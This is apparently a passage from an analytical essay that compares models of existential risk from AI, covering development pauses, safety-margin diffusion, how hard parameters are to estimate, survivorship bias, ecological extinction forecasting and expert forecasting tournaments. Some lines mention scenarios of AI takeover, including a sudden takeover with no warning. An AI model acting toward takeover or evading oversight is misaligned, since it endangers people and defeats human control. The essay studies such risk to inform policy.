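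People also disagree about whether a year or two would be enough. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small and that a full pause is neither feasible nor desirable. Lifland thinks very low risk requires many years of slowdown, and therefore an agreement with China. Gan's formula can support either view. With the usual safety effort, getting the risk below 5 percent would take a pause of nearly four years, but with learn-then-replay it would take one year if safety research is as productive as Gan's fit implies. Larsen and Dean think a year would probably not prevent an AI takeover and want to use it to negotiate something more durable. One such plan, the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, would delay superintelligence until 2040.

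The acceptable length of delay is also uncertain. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) argues that the United States can accept a slowdown because it has about nine times China's computing power. In Gan's model, a policy can guarantee both the hazard ceiling and a one-year limit on delay only if safety research is at least 0.57 times as productive as the fitted value. With a two-year limit, that minimum falls to 0.41.

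### What a moving margin would change

A fair comparison fits both kinds of model to the same two judgments, a 75 percent risk at full speed and a 40 percent risk after a year's pause at the start. If a driftless margin starts at 1, receives shocks only from development, and is safe once takeoff ends, then by the reflection principle a 75 percent risk requires a total variance of 9.8 over the takeoff. By the clock-change result, the total risk is the same even if most of this variance comes in the last three months, as in Gan's calibration. For the year's pause to lower the risk to 40 percent, each month of it has to add 0.137 to the margin.

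| Pause at the start | Gan's hazard model | Margin model |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75% | 75% |
| 6 weeks | 70.9% | 70.5% |
| 1 year | 40% | 40% |
| 2 years | 18% | 17% |
| 3 years | 8.5% | 5.9% |
| 5 years | 3.4% | 0.3% |

For pauses of up to two years, the results depend heavily on the two disputed judgments and very little on the choice of model. The models differ at five years mainly because Gan's includes a state hazard during the pause, which accounts for most of the 3.4 percent. The margin model in this example assumes no risk while development is paused.

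The models differ much more on when to pause. In Gan's baseline, an extra month of ordinary safety research helps most at the start and does harm after about month 16, because the AI systems in use by then are already dangerous. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect AI that can replace human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless development is deliberately slowed, so on Gan's account the best time to pause would be soon.

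In the margin model, the industry could save its year of delay, pausing only when the margin was about to reach zero and only for as long as necessary. The chance of catastrophe would still be exactly 40 percent. With either policy, catastrophe requires shocks that push the margin down by a total of 2.64, the starting margin of 1 plus the 1.64 that a full year's pause adds. But in a quarter of worlds the industry would never need to pause, and the average delay would be about seven months instead of twelve. Gan's models can't show this advantage because they leave out randomness.

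The emergency policy works only if people can observe the margin and the pause takes effect in time. A sudden takeover would give no warning, and if measurements were imprecise, the margin would reach zero in some worlds before anyone paused. Waiting would also be dangerous if the state hazard were high late in takeoff. An early pause is therefore safer if monitoring is poor.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has proposed a rule that also depends on the state of the world. Developers would agree on lower limits for *perplexity*, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and would not train models below them until people's ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a set milestone. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) judge that a simple version would help, but less than other ways of pacing AI, partly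 because developers could game the measure.

A margin model would also change the case against stagnation. In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's simplest model, a permanent halt makes catastrophe certain because the hazard stays at its current level forever. In a margin model, the risk depends on what continues during the halt. If safety gains still add 0.03 a year and the remaining shocks have a variance of 0.01 a year, the running example's chance of catastrophe is 0.2 percent. If the gains stop but those shocks continue, catastrophe is certain.

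It would not remove companies' reasons to race, since each would still bear only part of the danger it creates and gain from arriving first. But the value of another month's delay would depend on the margin, and would be lowest in the luckiest worlds. Companies would then race hardest where the margin was largest, much like the society in the earlier example that relaxed its efforts as danger receded.

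## Estimating the parameters and checking the model

Saving a pause for an emergency works only if somebody can measure the safety margin, and most other results for a moving margin require values for its drift and volatility. If we could measure the margin exactly, we could estimate its volatility fairly well from a few years of data, but estimating its drift would still take centuries.

### Why drift takes so long to learn

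An analyst who has measured the margin for $T$ years would estimate the drift by dividing the total change by the time:

$$\hat\mu = \frac{X_T - X_0}{T}.$$

The estimate uses only the first and last measurements, so adding more in between doesn't change it. The random part of the total change has a standard deviation of $\sigma\sqrt{T}$. Dividing by $T$ gives the estimate's standard error, $\sigma/\sqrt{T}$.

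Volatility affects every interval, however short. Over a month of the running example, the steady part of the change is 0.0017 and the random part is typically 0.058, so each month is an almost pure sample of the volatility. With $n$ such samples, the standard error of $\sigma$ is about $\sigma/\sqrt{2n}$:

| Years of data | Error in drift (true value 0.02) | Error in volatility (true value 0.2), measured yearly | Measured monthly |
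|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.063 | 0.045 | 0.013 |
| 100 | 0.020 | 0.014 | 0.004 |
| 400 | 0.010 | 0.007 | 0.002 |

It therefore takes 400 years of data to distinguish a drift of 0.02 from zero at two standard errors, and 1,600 years for a drift of 0.01. If the volatility were only 0.1, 100 years would be enough for a drift of 0.02, so a policy that reduces volatility also makes the drift easier to detect.

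Frequent measurement is less helpful if the measurements are imprecise. Suppose each measurement has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.1. The change between two measurements contains both errors, which add 0.02 to its variance. Yearly measurements then give an estimated variance of 0.06 a year instead of 0.04, and the hitting formula gives a 51 percent chance of catastrophe instead of 37. Monthly measurements add the 0.02 twelve times a year, which raises the estimated variance to 0.28 and the chance to 87 percent. Measurements five years apart give 0.044 and 40 percent.

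*Confidence Intervals for Extinction Risk* (Hakoyama, 2025) proposes a correction that uses the correlations between successive changes. An error that makes one year's change look too large makes the next look too small, so the errors cancel over longer periods. The correction also allows for runs of bad years.

### Short records of endangered species

Ecologists often have to judge a species' risk of extinction from 20 or 30 annual counts, a task they call *population viability analysis*. In 1991, Dennis, Munholland and Scott published a widely used method that treats the logarithm of the population as a diffusing margin above a low threshold.

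The method allows for missing years. If the logarithm changes by $\Delta_i$ over an interval of $\tau_i$ years, and there are $q$ such intervals, the estimated variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{(\Delta_i - \hat\mu\tau_i)^2}{\tau_i}.$$

The ecologist divides by $\tau_i$ because a two-year change has twice the variance of a one-year change. She then puts both estimates into the first-passage formula.

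For a safety margin that measured 1 at the start, 1.3 after one year, 1.1 after three and 1.12 after four, the method gives a drift of 0.03 and a volatility of 0.19. Both estimates are close to the running example's values, but the standard error of the drift is 0.09.

The original method attributes all the variability in the counts to the environment and none to counting errors. COSEWIC, the Canadian committee that assesses endangered species, also notes that the diffusion approximation performs poorly when populations are small and vary a lot from year to year.

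In 2000, Fieberg and Ellner warned that reliable forecasts reach only about 10 to 20 percent as far ahead as the data reach back. The running example shows why. Suppose an analyst has a century of exact measurements, knows the volatility and happens to estimate the drift correctly. The uncertainty in the drift alone gives these ranges:

| Forecast horizon | Estimated chance of catastrophe | 95 percent confidence interval |
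|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7% | 2–18% |
| 20 years | 15% | 4–40% |
| 100 years | 32% | 5–87% |
| No limit | 37% | 5–100% |

With only 25 years of data, the interval for the next century runs from 0.7 to 99.8 percent.

Holmes and colleagues seemed to contradict the warning in 2007, when they found fairly narrow intervals for many vertebrate species with only 20 years of counts. The two sides then wrote a joint reply, *Commentary on Holmes et al. (2007)* (Ellner and Holmes, 2008), which showed that the original theory still held. The vertebrate populations had a median volatility of only 0.08. At low volatility, most combinations of horizon and threshold give a risk close to 0 or 100 percent, where even a poor estimate of the drift has little effect on the estimated risk.

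In one of Hakoyama's examples, a population starts at about 300,000 times its threshold and typically shrinks by 6 percent a year. It will almost certainly survive a century and almost certainly be gone within 500 years. The forecast is uncertain only around year 215, when the average path crosses the threshold. Hakoyama also estimated extinction risks for a real species, the Japanese eel, from two 64-year harvest records. The estimates were far below the official thresholds for a threatened species, with narrow intervals. The official list classes the eel as endangered because its numbers have fallen so much, but a population can fall that much without being near zero.

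A world with a large safety margin could benefit in the same way. If the running example started at 5, a century of data would be enough to conclude with reasonable confidence that the next century's risk is below 10 percent. But this requires knowing that the margin is 5, and for AI nobody knows how far away the boundary is.

Ecologists also disagree about how well these forecasts work. Brook and colleagues tested them on 21 populations with long records and found that the predictions closely matched what happened. Coulson, Mace and colleagues replied that the choice of populations had biased the test. They argued that extinction forecasts can be accurate only if the data are extensive and reliable, and if future conditions resemble past ones or change predictably. The last condition is especially doubtful for AI, because the systems and the institutions that oversee them change within a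 few years.

Ranking risks may take less data than measuring them. *Reliability of Absolute and Relative Predictions of Population Persistence Based on Time Series* finds that reliable forecasts need several decades of data, while a decade is sometimes enough to rank populations by risk. Under some conditions, though, the rankings are consistently reversed.

### Records that only survivors can keep

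Anyone who studies a safety margin lives in a world where it hasn't yet reached zero. This *survivorship bias* makes the past look safer than it was. Suppose many worlds start with the running example's margin and volatility, and the ones that last a century each measure their drift:

| True drift | Share of worlds that last a century | Average drift the survivors measure |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 68% | 0.027 |
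| 0 | 38% | 0.016 |
| −0.02 | 13% | 0.009 |

Even when the true trend leads towards catastrophe, the survivors measure an upward trend on average.

An analyst can try to correct for this, but the right correction is disputed. Suppose drifts of 0.02 and −0.02 seem equally likely beforehand, and the margin has risen from 1 to 3 over a century. The ordinary calculation gives the positive drift a probability of 88 percent. If the analyst doesn't count survival as evidence, because only surviving worlds contain analysts, the probability is 58 percent.

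Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) assessed the methods that researchers use to put numbers on existential risk, reviewing 67 estimates covering 13 kinds of hazard. They note that most estimates ignore the gap in the historical record, which they call an "anthropic shadow". They also cite Gordon Woo's proposal to study near misses, since very rare events will probably be underrepresented in that record.

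In a diffusion model with a known boundary and volatility, near misses add nothing to the estimate of drift, because the estimate depends only on the first and last measurements. Near misses are much more useful when the boundary's location is unknown, because surviving a severe shock shows that the boundary lies below the lowest point the process reached.

### Species, states and empires

Historical survival data show whether older species and societies are more likely to fail than younger ones. If the hazard does not change with age, their lifetimes follow an exponential distribution.

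The extinction hazard for species is roughly constant. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* uses a *Weibull distribution*, in which the hazard is proportional to $t^{k-1}$, to describe marine microfossils whose extinction rate rises with age. Their $k$ is about 1.2, whereas a constant hazard would have $k = 1$. The paper also mentions data on marine plankton that hint at extinction rates falling slightly with age. The fossil record is biased, and extinction rates have changed over geological time, so small departures from a constant hazard are hard to interpret.

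The evidence on human societies is more divided. *Statistical Nature of Civilizational Threats*, an unpublished draft, reports that in 2011 Samuel Arbesman fitted an exponential distribution to the lifetimes of 41 empires, and that Anders Sandberg later got the same result with other datasets. *The Pattern of Agrarian Civilization Survivorship and Its Consequences* likewise finds what demographers call Type II survivorship, a death rate that does not change with age.

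Scheffer, van Nes and colleagues (2023), however, analysed hundreds of premodern states in *The vulnerability of aging states* and proposed a model in which young states are resilient and their risk of collapse rises for about 200 years before levelling off. Wand (2024), in *A Bayesian Approach*, explains that an exponential distribution predicts too many early collapses, whereas the lifetimes in the data cluster around 200 years.

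A safety margin that keeps returning to its usual level has a hazard of the same shape, low at first and then constant. This similarity doesn't show that states have such a margin, since other mechanisms could produce the same curve.

*Theories and Models* discusses an argument that societies age in reverse, so that the longer one has lasted, the longer it should be expected to continue. A driftless margin behaves this way because its chance of surviving $t$ years eventually shrinks like $1/\sqrt{t}$. A world that has already lasted a long time $t$ therefore has an even chance of lasting another $3t$ years.

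None of this is strong evidence about AI. When a state ends, most of its people usually survive, and another state often takes over the territory. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that even a long collapse of civilisation can be recoverable. Pooling lifetimes from many societies mixes fragile and robust ones, so selection can hide ageing in individual societies. None of the species or states in these datasets had to deal with advanced AI.

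Humanity's survival is evidence mainly about natural risks, because almost none of our 300,000 years involved exposure to AI. At a constant extinction risk of 1 in 100,000 a year, our chance of lasting that long would have been only 5 percent, which suggests (survivorship bias aside) that the natural risk is lower.

### Forecasts in place of data

When modellers lack relevant data, they often start from expert judgment. One source is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants were either experts on particular risks or *superforecasters*, people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, the median expert gave a 6 percent chance of human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 1 percent. Participants could earn money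 by persuading others, but few changed their minds.

Thirty-eight of the tournament's 172 questions now have answers. *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that both groups underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given a 2.3 percent chance, and experts 8.6 percent, to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did in July of that year. But the two groups were about equally accurate over all 38 questions, and participants' accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-run risk, so the experts' better forecast on the Olympiad question gives little reason to trust their 6 percent.

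Answers can also depend on how the question is asked. In a related survey of the public, people who gave odds instead of percentages put the risk of extinction about a million times lower. An employee of the institute, commenting personally, expected a smaller effect among the tournament's participants, because the experts mostly had views already and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That seems likely, but the size of the remaining effect is unknown.

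A forecast for 2100 also doesn't show how the risk is spread over time. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses the tournament's pandemic forecasts to set an annual rate of extra danger during a time of perils. It then adds an assumption that the forecasters didn't supply, which is that the present era has a constant yearly chance of ending, through either catastrophe or economic transformation.

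### One question, three models

In 2026, Sepulveda-Jimenez tested how much such assumptions matter by comparing three models of the probability that civilisation suffers an unrecoverable collapse within 1,000 years: a time-of-perils model, a Markov chain with several competing causes of collapse, and a causal model whose hazard depends on the hidden development of technological capability and governance.

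Sepulveda-Jimenez began with a probability distribution over the rates in these models, under which high rates tend to occur together. Humanity's long survival bounded the natural background rate, the only rate that data could identify. Sepulveda-Jimenez then updated the distribution using the tournament's extinction forecasts. The method partly pools the forecaster groups, so that they inform one another without having to agree. Sepulveda-Jimenez also left out each group in turn to see how much it affected the results.

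Across the models, the median estimate of the 1,000-year risk ranges from about 1 percent to about 49 percent. This spread is wider than the uncertainty within any one model, and Sepulveda-Jimenez attributes almost all of it to the choice of model structure. A single figure for long-run existential risk therefore depends mostly on which model is used.

The conclusion is persuasive, but the range probably overstates the effect of mathematical form alone. Sepulveda-Jimenez labels the 1 percent figure "post-alignment", which suggests that it describes a world where alignment has been solved. Part of the range may therefore come from different assumptions about whether that will happen.

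Forecasts of extinction are also hard to use for estimating collapse, because civilisation could collapse for good without everyone dying. The probability of an unrecoverable collapse may therefore be several times the probability of extinction. Sepulveda-Jimenez included a parameter for the relationship between the two, but the forecasts hardly changed its estimated value. Estimating it would require asking forecasters separate questions about collapse and recovery, since asking more people about extinction wouldn't help.

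A model's inputs can affect its estimate as much as its structure does. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that influenza research could start a pandemic. Both multiply the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it escapes control, yet they differ by more than seven orders of magnitude.

### Checking a model against its rivals

A modeller can find out how much a conclusion depends on structure by fitting several models to the same near-term risk and comparing their long-run answers. The table does this for the tournament's two medians, counting 78 years from 2022 to 2100. The margin models all have a volatility of 0.2, and their starting margins are chosen to match the forecast:

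| Model | 1,000-year risk, given 6% by 2100 | 1,000-year risk, given 1% by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Perils end in 2100, then 1 in 10,000 a century | 6% | 1% |
| Margin with drift 0.02 | 12% | 4% |
| The same, with half the hazard to 2100 from sudden events at a constant rate | 38% | 9% |
| Constant hazard | 55% | 12% |
| Margin with no drift | 60% | 47% |
| Margin with drift −0.02 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

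The two groups of forecasters' estimates for this century differ by a factor of six. The models' estimates for the next thousand years differ by much more, as they did for the two models matched to the running example's century risk. In the bottom row, the forecasters' disagreement hardly matters.

The sign of the drift is the most important thing to vary, since no realistic record could settle it.

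The next step is to add a sudden event that the margin can't absorb. In the table, this roughly triples the long-run risk of the model with positive drift when the forecast is 6 percent. Past data do little to rule out such events. Thirty years without one would rule out only rates above 10 percent a year with 95 percent confidence, and if the event would have killed everyone, survivorship bias weakens even that conclusion. Heavy-tailed losses warrant a separate test because ordinary years contain little information about the largest losses.

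The modeller should then average over the uncertain parameters instead of using only the best estimates. A reader of *Existential Risk Modelling with Continuous-Time Markov Chains* made this point about Toby Ord's figures, which already include uncertainty about the underlying rate. Treating such a figure as a known rate exaggerates how quickly risk accumulates. For example, a 6 percent risk by 2100 might combine a 10 percent chance that the true risk is 51 percent with a 90 percent chance that it is 1 percent. If the hazard in each case stays constant, the 1,000-year risk is 21 percent, compared with 55 percent if the risk by 2100 is known to be 6 percent.

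Averaging over the uncertainty in the drift can also raise the estimated risk. In the running example, an estimated drift of 0.02 with a standard error of 0.02 gives an average chance of catastrophe of 46 percent instead of 37 percent, because the true drift may be zero or negative.

Forecasts for earlier dates would help distinguish the models. If the risk by 2100 is 6 percent, a constant hazard implies a risk of 0.6 percent by 2030, while the margin model with positive drift implies about 0.004 percent. The Forecasting Research Institute says that most of the tournament's existential-risk forecasts for 2030 were very low. This is consistent with a margin that takes time to run out, but equally consistent with a hazard that grows as AI becomes more capable.

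A model's structure can make absorption certain even when the model is fitted to real data, as in Dhodapkar and Pishori's chain for AI agents, so it is also worth checking whether a striking result was built in.

The same comparison works for decisions. Gan's hazard model and the margin model fitted to match it gave nearly the same benefit for short pauses, so a policymaker who accepts the judgments behind them can use either to choose between a six-week and a one-year pause at the start of takeoff. Their results differed on when to pause, so choosing the timing requires evidence about whether anyone could see an emergency coming.
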